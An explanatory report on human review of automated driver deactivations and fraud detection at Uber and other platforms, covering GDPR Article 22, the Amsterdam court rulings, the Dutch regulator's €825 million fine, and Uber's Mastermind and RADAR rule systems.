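# Human review of AI decisions in ride-hailing and other platform services

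## Where people can take part in an automated decision

In human review, a person examines a decision that software has made or proposed, before or after it takes effect. Platform companies, which run online marketplaces for rides, deliveries, jobs or other services, use it for a small part of the decisions they automate because of the scale at which they operate. In the third quarter of 2026, Uber counted 4.1 billion trips and 215 million monthly users, according to secwatch.observer's *Uber Q3 gross bookings up 20% to $59.8B* (2026), a summary of the company's securities filing. That is roughly 45 million trips a day, or about 500 a second. On its earnings call a year earlier, Uber (2025) said it had 9.4 million drivers and couriers.

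Uber's privacy notice for drivers describes what the company leaves to software. Algorithms match riders with drivers by location, destination, traffic and past trips, and in some cities they set fares in advance based on driving conditions and demand. Other models compare a driver's selfie with the profile photo, check licences for alterations, and monitor location and payment data for unusual behaviour. If a check suggests fraud or danger, Uber may limit the driver's access to the app. Many platforms also use software to answer customers' complaints, and robotaxi companies use it to drive. A robotaxi can request remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere gives advice while the vehicle keeps control of the driving.

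### One fraud flag, from signal to appeal

Petra, a fictional driver, is in the middle of an evening shift when her phone breaks. She logs in on a spare one, and the broken phone stays online in her bag. Two devices are now online under one account. Uber's slide set *Driver access to the platform* (2023) lists this pattern among the signs of fraud. It can mean that the account holder has lent the account to somebody else.

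A model combines this signal with others and gives the account a fraud score of 0.93 out of 1. The company has set two limits. Below 0.60 nothing happens, between 0.60 and 0.90 an analyst reviews the case, and from 0.90 upwards the software blocks the account. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, describes the same split into approval, review and blocking at financial institutions. The upper limit is a confidence threshold, the level of model certainty above which software acts alone and below which a person decides. If the company had set it at 0.95, an analyst would have seen Petra's case, but coverage, the share of cases the software handles without a person, would have been lower.

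The software blocks Petra's account. In this report, "deactivation" means any such block, temporary or permanent, although Uber uses the word only for permanent ones. A notice in the app gives the reason and has a button to request a review. Petra uploads the receipt from the repair shop, and four days later a member of staff reopens the account.

Knowles and Green (2026), in *Uber deactivation blunder*, reported on a driver near Chicago who lost income after, by her account, Uber wrongly marked her temporary licence as fraudulent. Uber told Knowles and Green that the cause was not "AI", so a person or a simpler program could have made the mistake.

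Staff could have taken part in Petra's case at five points. A fraud team could have tested the two-device rule on past trips and approved or rejected it, though nobody would have known about a broken phone yet. An analyst could have approved the individual block. The software could also have let the analyst choose among several measures, such as a block, a request for a new selfie or no action. Kaya and Bogers studied this kind of arrangement in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) at the Danish job portal Jobindex, where recruiters can use a list of recommended candidates or search the database themselves.

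At the fourth point, the software handles the case but gives a person one question it cannot settle, such as whether two photos show the same face. Uber's privacy notice describes a similar process, in which specialised agents manually examine documents or photos that automated checks flag. If the agents find one invalid, deactivation may follow. The last point is the appeal.

| Point | What the person decides | If the person does nothing |
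|---|---|---|
| Approving the rule | Whether software may block accounts on this pattern | The rule never goes live |
| Approving the case | Whether to block Petra | Her account stays open |
| Choosing among suggestions | Which measure to apply, if any | No measure applies |
| Answering the machine's request | One question inside the case | The case waits, or a preset default applies |
| Hearing the appeal | Whether to reopen the account | The block stands |

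### In, on and out of the loop

The right-hand column of the table defines three terms that writers often mix up. With a human in the loop, a person must act before a decision takes effect. With a human on the loop, the software acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. With the human out of the loop, the software acts and nobody can step in.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch. A process can't proceed until the person in the loop acts, but it continues unless the person on the loop stops it. An analyst who must click "approve" before a driver is blocked is a gate. If the block instead takes effect unless she vetoes it within thirty seconds, she is a switch. The two screens might look almost identical, but if she is too busy to review a case, the driver keeps working under the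 first design and is blocked under the second.

The terms describe a person's place in a particular decision, so one company can fit all of them. Petra's platform had people in the loop when it adopted the rule and would have had someone in the loop for a score of 0.80, but nobody was in the loop for a score of 0.93. Baum and Laux treat limits that people set in advance, and revise after seeing the results, as a separate kind of on-the-loop control. These limits affect every later decision, but people don't intervene in individual ones. Similarly, a weekly review of the logs can change next week's blocks but comes too late to change today's.

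An appeal fits the scheme less well because human review comes only after the block has taken effect, and the driver has to request it. Usually nobody was monitoring the system when it blocked the driver. Much of an appeal's value depends on how long the driver waits.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls human approval in the loop the strongest but slowest control, and warns that it turns into rubber-stamping when too many cases arrive. Human monitoring on the loop keeps decisions fast but relies on people's attention, which fades.

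### Why companies keep people

The plainest reason for human review is that some errors are far worse than the burden of a review. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, calculate when review is worthwhile for software that predicts when river water is too warm for salmon. In their example, a missed warm day counts as a loss of 100 units, a false alarm as three and an expert's review as one. If the reviewer is always right, a "safe" prediction is worth reviewing once its chance of being wrong passes 1%, but a "too warm" prediction only once it passes 33%. A platform that uses one threshold for every kind of decision ignores these differences in harm.

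Another reason for human review is that a model's confidence means little for cases unlike those it learned from. Yu and colleagues added a check that sends unfamiliar cases to a person, then applied the system to ten river stations that were new to the system. The check flagged every case. Reviewing everything was the cheapest policy at eight of the ten stations, assuming reviewers made no mistakes and had unlimited time. A fraud team facing a new city or a new type of phone would make some mistakes and have limited time.

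People also produce the evidence that automation relies on. Deng points out that fraud labels arrive late, through disputes and investigations, and that a company's own decisions affect which outcomes it observes. He proposes that analysts check a random sample of the cases that software handles alone. In a simulation on online payment data, checking 5% of these cases left people reviewing 27.0% of all cases, because there was too little evidence to automate more. Checking 10% lowered the total to 23.2%, but checking 30% raised it to 37.6%.

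Herrmann (2026), in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, writes that an organisation can either use only highly reliable software or use weaker software under strict oversight, with staff making up for its faults. Staff who interpret the output together can also improve the rules.

Some laws require a person to take part in an automated decision. Drivers and customers may also distrust a service if they can't reach a person. Several of the professionals interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) expected to start with people in the loop and move them on to the loop as confidence in the software grew. One, from the energy industry, spoke of a time when "we can incrementally release the human".

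### When a review pays for itself

Whether to release the human from a given decision is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose that software would otherwise block every account it flags, and that the company is considering a review before each block. The review pays when

**e·d·L > (1 − e)·w·F + c**

The left side is the harm that an average review prevents, where e is the share of flags that are wrong, d is the share of those wrong flags that the reviewer catches, and L is the harm of a wrongful block. The right side is the harm that an average review causes plus its cost, where w is the share of correct flags that the reviewer wrongly reverses, F is the harm of leaving a fraudulent account open, and c is the cost of one review.

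In an invented example, 5% of fraud flags are wrong. A reviewer catches 60% of the wrong flags but also mistakenly reverses 2% of the right ones. Each review costs €3, and each fraudulent account she reopens costs the company €200. Of 1,000 flags, 50 are wrong and she catches 30 of them. She also reopens 19 fraudulent accounts, which costs €3,800, and the reviews cost €3,000. The company therefore spends €6,800 to prevent 30 wrongful blocks, so review is worth its cost if a wrongful block does more than about €227 of harm.

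If d falls to 10% because the reviewer is tired or trusts the score too much, she catches five wrong flags instead of 30. The other costs stay the same, so the break-even harm rises to €1,360. Yu and colleagues give a second test, under which review raises accuracy only if the reviewer is right more often than the software on the cases she receives. The software is right on 950 of the 1,000 flags, the careful reviewer on 961 and the inattentive one on 936, so the inattentive reviewer leaves more errors than the software alone. Her review could still be worth its cost if wrongful blocks were harmful enough, because the break-even formula weighs errors by their harm, while accuracy counts them all equally.

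The result depends on whose harm is counted in L, which the formula doesn't specify. If Petra loses four evenings at €80 each, her loss is €320 and the careful review is worth having. A company that counts only its lost commission, say €60, would conclude that it isn't.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a similar rule that uses a single figure for the errors that remain after review. Keeping d and w separate is more useful for suspensions, because one kind of mistake harms an honest driver and the other harms the platform and its customers. Both versions leave out delay, the value of feedback and the effect on drivers' trust.

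Data on review times and error rates are also hard to find. *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of fraud in instant payments, has to assume that analysts take a median of six minutes per case, citing no public source, and that they wrongly refuse 3% of legitimate payments. If Uber's software flagged one trip in a thousand, an invented rate, reviewing each for six minutes would take about 4,500 hours a day, or some 560 people working eight-hour shifts. Reviewing every case makes no sense when the sums at stake are tiny. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), a test of fraud detection for software that spends money, rules out reviewing individual payments because of the cost, and instead examines how much evidence must build up against a program before a review is worthwhile.

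### What "human in the loop" can hide

A company can truthfully say that a person reviews every case even when that person has almost no effect on the decisions. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) object to the phrase "human in the loop" for this reason. Their title, modelled on "greenwashing", refers to language that presents a system in the best light without disclosing whether the person has any effect. They think part of the problem is that the phrase merges two ideas: being in a control loop, which means changing what the machine does next, and being kept "in the loop" by colleagues, which only means receiving information. They advise readers to ask whether the person takes part in training the model or in making the decision, what effect the person has, and what evidence supports the claim.

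*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the phrase "human in the loop" to three fields with different aims: preventing harm in aviation, authorising the use of autonomous weapons, and supplying training data in machine learning. It also describes "approval fatigue", in which people who face a stream of requests stop paying close attention to what they approve.

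Uber's promise of human review varies by country. In the Italian version of *Understanding why drivers can lose access to their accounts*, Uber writes that there will "always be a manual human review". In the American version, *Understanding why drivers and delivery people can lose access to their accounts*, it writes that manual reviews "will always play a role". In the Kenyan version, *Understanding why drivers and couriers can lose access to their accounts*, Uber offers a manual review "where possible", but its commitment on fraud is firmer than in the American version because it makes deactivation depend on a comprehensive human review.

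Uber promises in *Putting Fairness in the Driver's Seat* (2026) that a real person evaluates every appeal. Three days after Uber published it, Rideshare Drivers United, a group representing about 20,000 app-based workers, sued the company. According to Wallace's *Rideshare Drivers United Sues Uber* (2026), the group alleges that Uber has failed to provide the appeals process that California's Proposition 22 requires.

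The reversal rate, the share of reviewed or appealed decisions that reviewers change, is a weak guide on its own to the quality of review, though outsiders sometimes use it. The careful reviewer in the example changes 49 of 1,000 decisions, 30 of them rightly. Someone who reversed 49 decisions at random would have the same reversal rate but would catch two or three wrongful blocks. To tell the two reviewers apart, a company has to determine which decisions in a sample of reviewed cases were correct, then count the machine errors that reviewers let through and the correct decisions that they overturned.

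## Uber's driver deactivations: the Dutch court cases and the €825 million fine

When Uber blocks a driver in Europe, it matters legally whether a person took a real part in the decision, because Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that software makes alone. The regulation has applied across the European Union since 2018. Drivers have used Article 22 against Uber in the courts of Amsterdam, where the company has its European headquarters, and in a complaint to the French regulator. Amsterdam judges reached opposite conclusions about the same team of Uber reviewers in 2021 and 2023. In August 2026 the Dutch regulator fined the company €824,990,000 for blocks that it found had been made without any human involvement.

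### What Article 22 prohibits

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) describes this as a prohibition in principle and mentions its nickname, the Kafka provision. The EU's 1995 data protection directive already contained a similar rule, inspired by French law, but it had little effect in practice.

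Read literally, the word "solely" would exempt any process in which an employee clicks a button at the end. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) points out that much automated decision-making only supplements human judgment and so appears to escape the ban. European data protection authorities narrowed this gap in guidelines they first adopted in 2017. Metikoš (2023) explains in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* ("Explain it to me one more time") that the guidelines treat a decision as fully automated unless a person intervenes meaningfully. Merely approving the software's decision as a formality doesn't count, and the person needs the authority and competence to change the outcome.

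The law is less clear when a reviewer has full authority but nearly always follows the score. According to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), Article 22 has so far not accounted for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong. In a related case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held in December 2023 that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* infers that a company could follow the human oversight rules of the EU's AI Act and still make automated decisions under Article 22. The same reasoning might apply to a fraud score that analysts almost always follow.

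A decision has legal effects if it changes someone's rights, as a court ruling or a decision about a state pension does. "Similarly significant" effects are harder to define, and Dutch courts have interpreted the term case by case. In 2020 the Hague District Court examined SyRI, a government system that combined data to find possible welfare fraud. It found that submitting a risk report about a person had a significant effect on them, though not a legal one, according to *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025). The court did not decide whether SyRI met the rest of Article 22's definition.

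In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court considered a case about smaller sums. Software at the ride-hailing company Ola deducted money from drivers for rides that it classed as invalid. The court held that these penalties had a significant effect on drivers because they affected the drivers' rights under their contracts, according to *The Ola & Uber judgments* (Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021).

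The ban has three exceptions. A company may leave a decision to software if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Consent would be a weak basis for blocking drivers, because it must be freely given and a driver who refuses may be unable to work. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. *The European Union general data protection regulation* gives the example of an insurance customer who can phone and ask a human to reconsider an automated decision about her contract. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) counts 19 policies that restrict solely automated decisions, 12 of which explicitly include a right to human intervention.

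Uber could therefore comply in two ways. It could meaningfully involve a person in the decision before a block takes effect, which puts the decision outside the ban. Or it could let software block drivers without human involvement, if it can show that an exception applies and if a person is available afterwards. In that case, it has to tell drivers that software makes the decision and give them meaningful information about the logic and the likely consequences.

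### The Amsterdam rulings of 2021

Uber lost the first Amsterdam deactivation case because it did not appear in court. The British App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU) had sued on behalf of six drivers whom Uber had dismissed for alleged fraud. One of them, Abdifatah Abdalla, told ITV News that he had also lost his work with two other ride-hailing companies, Kapten and Bolt (*Dutch court orders Uber to reinstate six drivers fired for app fraud*, 2021). Uber's systems had detected "irregular trips" in one case and software that manipulated the driver app in another, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021). The drivers got no further explanation and had no right of appeal.

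Nobody appeared for Uber, and the court declared that the decisions were solely automated, annulled them and ordered the company to reinstate the drivers. The judgment dates from 24 February 2021, as lecture slides on the Dutch law blog Zwenneblog (2022) confirm, and so came before the better-known rulings of March. UK Human Rights Blog dates the order to 14 April, the day ITV News reported it. Uber said it had not known about the case. When a defendant is absent, a Dutch court normally grants the claim unless it looks unlawful or unfounded. Because nobody had presented evidence about how Uber reviewed fraud cases, the judgment is weak evidence of whether people took part in the decisions.

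In March 2021 the same court ruled on three cases that Uber and Ola did contest. In one, drivers whose accounts Uber had permanently deactivated for fraud asked the court to find that software had made the decisions and to order Uber to explain the logic behind them.

Uber replied that its software only flagged possible fraud. It said a specialised team then investigated, using internal protocols and its own experience, and could deactivate an account only if two employees agreed. According to the law firm De Clercq, the court ruled on the basis of this explanation that meaningful human intervention had taken place. Article 22 therefore did not apply, and the drivers had no right to learn about the algorithm.

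The court had not checked whether the team worked as Uber described. Dutch civil procedure treats uncontested statements as proven, and Gellert and colleagues report that the drivers had not contested Uber's description. The researchers still considered the case clear-cut because a whole team had made the decisions. Ola, by contrast, had to explain its automatic deductions, so drivers could demand an explanation for losing part of a fare at Ola but not for losing an entire account at Uber.

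### The 2023 appeal

Four drivers took the deactivation case to the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, which ruled on 4 April 2023. The law firm BDK Advokati describes the facts in *Uber judgment*. Uber had sent each driver a message saying it had deactivated their account for fraud. Only the third driver's message specified the behaviour. Uber had told all four that the decision was final.

The company again described a process that started with software and ended with people. A program called ERAF applied dozens of rules to detect possible fraud, and two members of the operational risk team in Krakow, Poland, made the decision. Their protocols required them to analyse facts and circumstances beyond the software's output before they confirmed or ruled out fraud.

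The court considered the effects on drivers serious. They had lost income and could no longer earn back their investments. Uber had also ended their contracts, which is a legal effect. An accusation of fraud could also threaten a driver's taxi licence, and Uber had written in an August 2020 email that it might notify the police in certain circumstances.

The court held that the decisions about three of the four drivers were solely automated and that Uber had infringed Article 22. It found no proof that the work in Krakow was "much more than a purely symbolic act". Worker Info Exchange, which helps workers obtain their data and brought the case, quotes this passage of the judgment in *Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU* (2023).

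Uber had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge the employees had, so the court could not tell whether they could judge a fraud signal. Uber also had not explained how the employees had influenced the decisions. The court saw no sign that anyone had contacted the three drivers or let them give their view. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court also lacked examples or figures for a procedure in which Uber first warned and temporarily blocked a driver, then had the risk team talk to the driver before deciding on permanent removal.

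The third driver lost. Uber stated that it had interviewed this driver before the deactivation, and nobody disputed this. The court found it sufficiently plausible that a person had really intervened. It did not have to decide whether the interview was fair or whether the accusation was true.

Published summaries of this judgment disagree. Worker Info Exchange writes that the court found that all four drivers had been "robo-fired". WageIndicator concludes that every case involved meaningful human intervention, which repeats the 2021 outcome and contradicts its own account of the appeal court's reasoning. BDK Advokati reports that three drivers succeeded and one did not, which fits Metikoš, who notes that the court rejected one driver's request. Eurofound (2023), an EU agency that studies working conditions, also records that the court rejected Uber's "human in the loop" defence because the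 reviews were only symbolic.

Both courts heard nearly the same description of the team in Krakow. The first court accepted it in 2021 because the drivers had not challenged it, but in 2023 the appeal court required Uber to support it with evidence, which Uber did not do. The appeal court did not establish that the employees clicked "approve" without looking. They may have investigated carefully and left no record that Uber was able or willing to produce. This possibility did not change the legal result, because a company that relies on human review has to be able to demonstrate it.

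This offers a practical way to distinguish formal review from meaningful review. Two approvals and a written protocol look the same whether or not the reviewers think about the case. The court asked about things that vary from case to case, such as what the reviewers had learned apart from the score and whether it had made a difference. For Petra, the fictional driver with two phones, a useful record would include the repair receipt, the name and training of the employee who read it, and the reason for reopening the account.

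Talking to drivers also costs more than reading a file. In the earlier invented example, a €3 review was worth its cost if a wrongful block did more than about €227 of harm. Suppose a conversation raises the cost to €10 and the share of wrong flags caught from 60% to 80%, with everything else unchanged. For 1,000 flags, the company now spends €13,800 to prevent 40 wrongful blocks, so the break-even harm rises to €345 per block. Petra, who earns €80 an evening, would lose that much within five evenings. For permanent removals, a conversation is easily worth its cost if the company counts the driver's loss.

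### The order to explain and the €584,000 penalty

Because the decisions about the three drivers were solely automated, Uber also owed them an explanation. Uber objected that the details of its fraud detection were trade secrets, which drivers could use to evade the system and competitors could copy. The court held that this did not justify withholding everything. It issued two other judgments against Uber and Ola on the same day. According to Metikoš, who discusses all three, companies must disclose the factors behind a decision and their relative weight at an aggregate level. The information must be complete enough for the person to understand the reasons.

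Metikoš criticises the court for limiting this right to solely automated decisions. Software can be crucial to a decision that a person formally makes, and the person affected would want an explanation just as much. In 2020, the Austrian data protection authority had read the same provision more broadly and granted a request even though the decision was not fully automated. Under the Amsterdam reading, the driver whom Uber had interviewed could not demand to know how the fraud software worked. A company that adds genuine human review is therefore exempt from both the ban and the duty to explain the algorithm, even if the algorithm still supplies most of the evidence.

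Uber did not give the other drivers the information the court had ordered it to provide. In October 2023, an Amsterdam court ordered it to pay €584,000 to two of them, one in Britain and one in Portugal, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023). Anton Ekker, the drivers' lawyer, said in a statement published by the ADCU that drivers had been fighting for this information for several years.

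In response to the penalty, Uber told TechCrunch (2023) that its trust and safety teams had reviewed the accounts at the time, and that the court had "confirmed that the review process was carried out by our human teams". That is hard to reconcile with the appeal court's April judgment, unless Uber meant only that employees handled the files. The court had acknowledged that Uber claimed this, but found too little evidence that the employees made a difference.

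### The €825 million fine

The court cases were about permanent removals for fraud, where Uber could at least point to a team in Krakow as evidence of human review. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), examined blocks that software had imposed directly.

The AP's investigation began with a French complaint. The Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, filed it with the French regulator, CNIL, in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers, and added to it in 2021. In *Automated decisions* (2026), CNIL explains that the AP took charge because Uber has its main European establishment in the Netherlands. Before ruling on automated decisions, the last part of the complaint, the AP had fined Uber €10 million in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers properly and €290 million in July 2024 for transferring data outside the EU.

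The AP made its decision on 17 August 2026 and announced it on 21 August, after Reuters had obtained a copy. *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (Sterling, 2026) reports that Uber's systems temporarily suspended drivers for suspected fraud, for example when the software flagged a driver for taking unnecessary detours to raise the fare or accepting trips without intending to complete them. The software also temporarily deactivated drivers whose customer ratings were too low and, according to the AP, permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. The practices ran from 2018 to 2022.

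CNIL summarises the AP's reasoning as a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions. Blocked drivers could not take rides or earn money through Uber, so even a temporary block had a significant effect. Ravia and Hammer (2026), of the law firm Pearl Cohen, also link the effect to drivers' loss of income during deactivation in *Dutch Data Protection Authority Fines Uber €825 Million for Fully Automated Deactivation*. The AP also found that Uber had told drivers too little about the automated decisions. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national authorities, lists Article 13, on information for the people concerned, alongside Article 22 in its summary of the case.

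Monique Verdier, the AP's deputy chair, said that drivers had lost their income "from one moment to the next". *FareShare* (2025), a study of deactivated drivers, describes similar experiences in the United States. In the study, drivers learn suddenly through a pop-up, a text message or an email that they have been blocked, and the platforms lack clear thresholds for blocking them.

The AP calculated the fine from Uber's worldwide turnover, which it put at about €44.5 billion for 2025. The GDPR caps such fines at 4% of turnover, or roughly €1.78 billion, so Uber's fine was a little under half the maximum. It was the second-largest GDPR fine to date, after the €1.2 billion that Ireland's regulator imposed on Meta in 2023. According to PPC Land (2026), a news site about digital marketing, the AP has not said how many drivers the blocks affected or how much of the fine relates to each infringement.

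### Uber's reply

Uber called the fine disproportionate and said that few drivers were affected. It told Reuters that it had deactivated 126 drivers in Europe in 2021 because of low ratings. That figure covers only one of the five calendar years and excludes the other ground, suspected fraud. Suspensions for suspected fraud were the origin of the French complaint, according to DutchNews' *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights* (2026). They could be far more numerous, but Uber has given no total. Uber said that they were usually brief and that no driver permanently lost an account over suspected fraud without human review.

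The AP says that a computer permanently removed some drivers over low ratings, whereas Uber told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations. DutchNews, drawing on the Reuters report, writes that Uber "no longer" does so, which would be an admission that it once did. Sterling's original wording is a flat denial and is better evidence of Uber's position. Both sides could be describing the same process. If an employee approved a weekly list of drivers below the minimum rating, Uber would count that as human review, but the AP might consider it a formality. Case records of the kind the appeal court asked for in 2023 could settle the matter.

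According to the AP, Uber has since ended the practices. The company says that its current policies include human review and let drivers dispute a suspension. Under its Colorado policy (Uber, 2025), drivers can request a review in the app and submit evidence such as audio or video recordings. Uber also acknowledges there that some customers abuse ratings and complaints, often to get a refund, and says it tries to keep their allegations out of deactivation decisions. If ratings can be dishonest, a low average is weak evidence of bad driving unless someone checks the reasons for it.

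Uber announced an appeal on the day of the fine, and PPC Land reports that it has filed one. The appeal appears to be pending as of early December 2026. Uber is also still contesting the fines of 2023 and 2024. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis which found that nearly 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced so far had been annulled or were under challenge. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the French drivers request their data, is preparing a class action for compensation.

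### Can software block first and a person review later?

Verdier said a human should have reviewed Uber's blocks before they took effect. For some kinds of fraud, that review would give the fraudster more time. But a temporary block can cost an honest driver several days' income, even if a reviewer later lifts it.

A small calculation shows why platforms prefer to block accounts before reviewing them. Suppose an honest driver loses €20 for every hour of a wrongful block, and 5% of fraud flags are wrong. Blocking every flagged driver then costs honest drivers an average of €1 per flag for each hour until the review. Leaving the accounts open costs an average of 95% of what a fraudulent account takes in an hour. Blocking first therefore does less harm overall if a fraudulent account takes more than about €1.05 an hour. If half the flags were wrong, that threshold would rise to €20.

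The length of the wait doesn't affect this comparison, since both kinds of harm grow with each hour, but it matters a great deal to the driver. A review that comes after 15 minutes of working time costs her €5, while Petra's four lost evenings cost her €320. The two designs also give the platform different incentives to review quickly. Slow reviews cost it money if accounts stay open in the meantime. If it blocks accounts first, honest drivers bear most of the cost, and the platform loses only its commission and some goodwill.

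One remedy would be to pay drivers cleared by a review for the time they lost waiting. If 50 of 1,000 flags were wrong and each of those drivers waited four evenings, as Petra did, the company would owe €16,000. If it finished every review within 15 minutes, it would owe €250. It could compare the €15,750 difference with the wages of extra reviewers.

The calculation assumes that fraud continues at a steady rate until somebody blocks the account. Many of the signals in the Dutch case don't fit that assumption. The table compares them with the suspicion that a stranger is using an account, as in Petra's case. The lesser measures are illustrations, not descriptions of Uber's policy.

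| Signal | Harm while a person reviews the case | Measure short of a full block |
|---|---|---|
| Low customer ratings | Perhaps a few more poor trips | A warning and time to improve |
| Suspected detours to raise fares | Some overcharging, which Uber can refund | Holding back the disputed part of the fare |
| Accepting trips without completing them | Riders wait for cars that don't come | A short pause in new trip offers |
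| A stranger may be using the account | Passengers may ride with an unchecked driver | A new selfie before the next trip |

The need for speed does not justify automatic blocks for low ratings, because an average rating changes over many trips and the platform has time for a person to review the case. A suspicious detour is already over when the software detects it, and the company can correct the fare later. A driver who repeatedly accepts trips without completing them does continuing harm, but a pause of a few minutes would stop some of it. An immediate block is much easier to justify when someone other than the registered driver may be carrying passengers, especially if the person holding the phone refuses to take a selfie or fails the identity check.

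Even a justified block needs a legal basis. Uber said its suspensions were usually brief, so it could argue that a short block doesn't affect a driver significantly. The AP did not accept this. The argument is also difficult to make after the Ola ruling, in which the District Court considered automatic deductions for invalid rides significant, since a one-evening block can cost a driver more than such a deduction. A pause of a few minutes would be easier to defend.

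Alternatively, Uber could argue that rapid blocking is necessary for its contract with drivers. It would have to explain why a lesser measure or a faster human review would not be enough, and give drivers a real opportunity to reach someone who can reverse the block. A national law could also authorise automated blocks, and the GDPR's preamble mentions fraud monitoring as a possible purpose of such laws. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22. According to PPC Land, the proposal would let a company decide by automated means alone even if a human could have made the decision. The EU's Platform Work Directive, by contrast, requires a human to decide on suspensions.

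The 2023 judgment offers some guidance on what a review after a temporary block should involve. The appeal court looked for cases in which Uber blocked a driver, then talked to them before making the final decision. It was judging permanent removals, so it did not approve automatic temporary blocks, but its questions suggest that a conversation during the block could have helped show that people made the decision to remove the driver. For this to work, the notice has to tell the driver what Uber suspects, because Petra can send a repair receipt only if she knows that the second phone is the problem.

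A platform could also set the block to end automatically, for example after two hours, unless an employee had examined the case and confirmed it. A shortage of reviewers would then no longer keep honest drivers offline for days. Software would still start the block alone, and Article 22 could still apply to those two hours.

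## Uber's fraud detection: people approve the rule, not each case

When a customer requests a ride or orders a meal, Uber has a fraction of a second to judge whether the payment is likely to be good. No employee could examine the order that quickly, so Uber's analysts decide which patterns the software should act on, and the software applies each rule to every order that matches. In the case of Petra, the driver with two phones, a fraud team would have tested the two-device rule at this stage, before her phone broke.

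### Mastermind, the rule engine

Before Uber built its rule engine, Mastermind, its logic for stopping fraud was scattered across the company's code. An analyst who spotted a pattern had to ask an engineer to program a rule against it. The engine's second version let analysts write, test and launch a rule themselves within minutes (Diao and Geracioti, *Mastermind*, 2017).

A rule states where it applies, which conditions an order must meet, and what happens to an order that meets all of them. Mastermind might slow down a user's ride requests if the risk is moderate, or reject the request and ban the user if the risk is high. Analysts could first run a rule in "Evaluate" mode, in which the engine recorded matches but took no action.

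A small mistake in a rule can do a lot of damage. In the programming language that Uber started from, a missing value counted as less than 1, so a rule to ban users with a value below 1 would also have banned users whose data had failed to load. Uber's engineers therefore disabled comparisons with missing values.

According to Diao and Geracioti, most rules also worked for only several weeks before fraudsters adapted and the rules produced more false positives (good orders wrongly treated as fraud). Meanwhile, analysts added 200 new rules in the first three months of the second version. Many old rules may contribute little. Aparício, Barata and Bravo (2020), in *ARMS*, used software to choose which rules to keep at two companies, and maintained the original performance with about 50% of the rules at one and 20% at the other.

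### How RADAR finds an attack

Finding new fraud patterns was still manual work. In a 2016 profile of Uber's fraud team, the analyst Tara Mitchell said that she looked through accounts and data herself and worked on whatever was having the biggest financial impact on Uber that day. Uber's *Project RADAR* (2022) describes a system that automated much of this search and proposed rules for analysts to approve.

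RADAR monitored two kinds of loss. In one, Uber completes an order but can't collect the payment. In the other, called a chargeback, Uber collects the payment, but the customer disputes it and the bank refunds the money. Both take time to identify, because customers may dispute a charge weeks later and some unpaid orders are just paid late. A sudden rise in losses could therefore be due to fraud or a busy evening.

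The software dealt with this by tracking both when the order took place and when the payment data arrived. For each part of the business, it recorded losses by the hour and forecast normal losses using a statistical model of trends and seasonal patterns. It treated a large departure from the forecast as an anomaly. RADAR combined dozens of such signals to decide whether an attack was under way.

RADAR then estimated how large the losses would be once all the payment data were in. Suppose Monday's orders in one city show €12,000 of losses by Thursday, when €5,000 would be normal. If 40% of the final losses usually appear within three days, Monday's losses will eventually reach about €30,000. RADAR compared such forecasts with a threshold, sent only the severe cases to analysts as tasks in the project-tracking program Jira, and logged the others. Uber's reason was that people can't respond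 to alerts if too many are irrelevant.

Uber has since found a way to learn of some disputes sooner. In July 2025 it described using fraud alerts from card networks, which arrive on average four to five days before the chargebacks.

### From a pattern to a rule

Once RADAR had detected an attack, it searched for features that the fraudulent orders had in common, such as the type of card. It used FP-Growth, an algorithm that finds combinations of features that often occur together. Many of these were too broad and would have stopped large numbers of good trips, so RADAR tested the combinations on a sample of orders, then on the full data, and kept those with high precision, the share of matching orders that are fraudulent.

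In an invented example, a city has 20,000 food orders in a week, 300 of them fraudulent. The algorithm proposes three rules.

| Orders that the rule would stop | Bad orders | Good orders | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid with a prepaid card | 270 | 2,130 | 11% |
| Prepaid card, account opened the same day | 252 | 168 | 60% |
| Prepaid card, account opened the same day, order above €80 | 240 | 10 | 96% |

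If the company requires 95% precision, the analyst sees only the narrowest rule, which would miss 60 bad orders and stop 10 good ones.

The analyst should start with those ten. Suppose eight came from one student residence in the first week of term, when new students were ordering for their whole corridor. If more students arrive the next week and the fraudsters move elsewhere, the rule might stop 60 good orders and 40 bad ones, lowering its precision to 40%. An analyst who knew about the start of term could exclude the area or wait a week.

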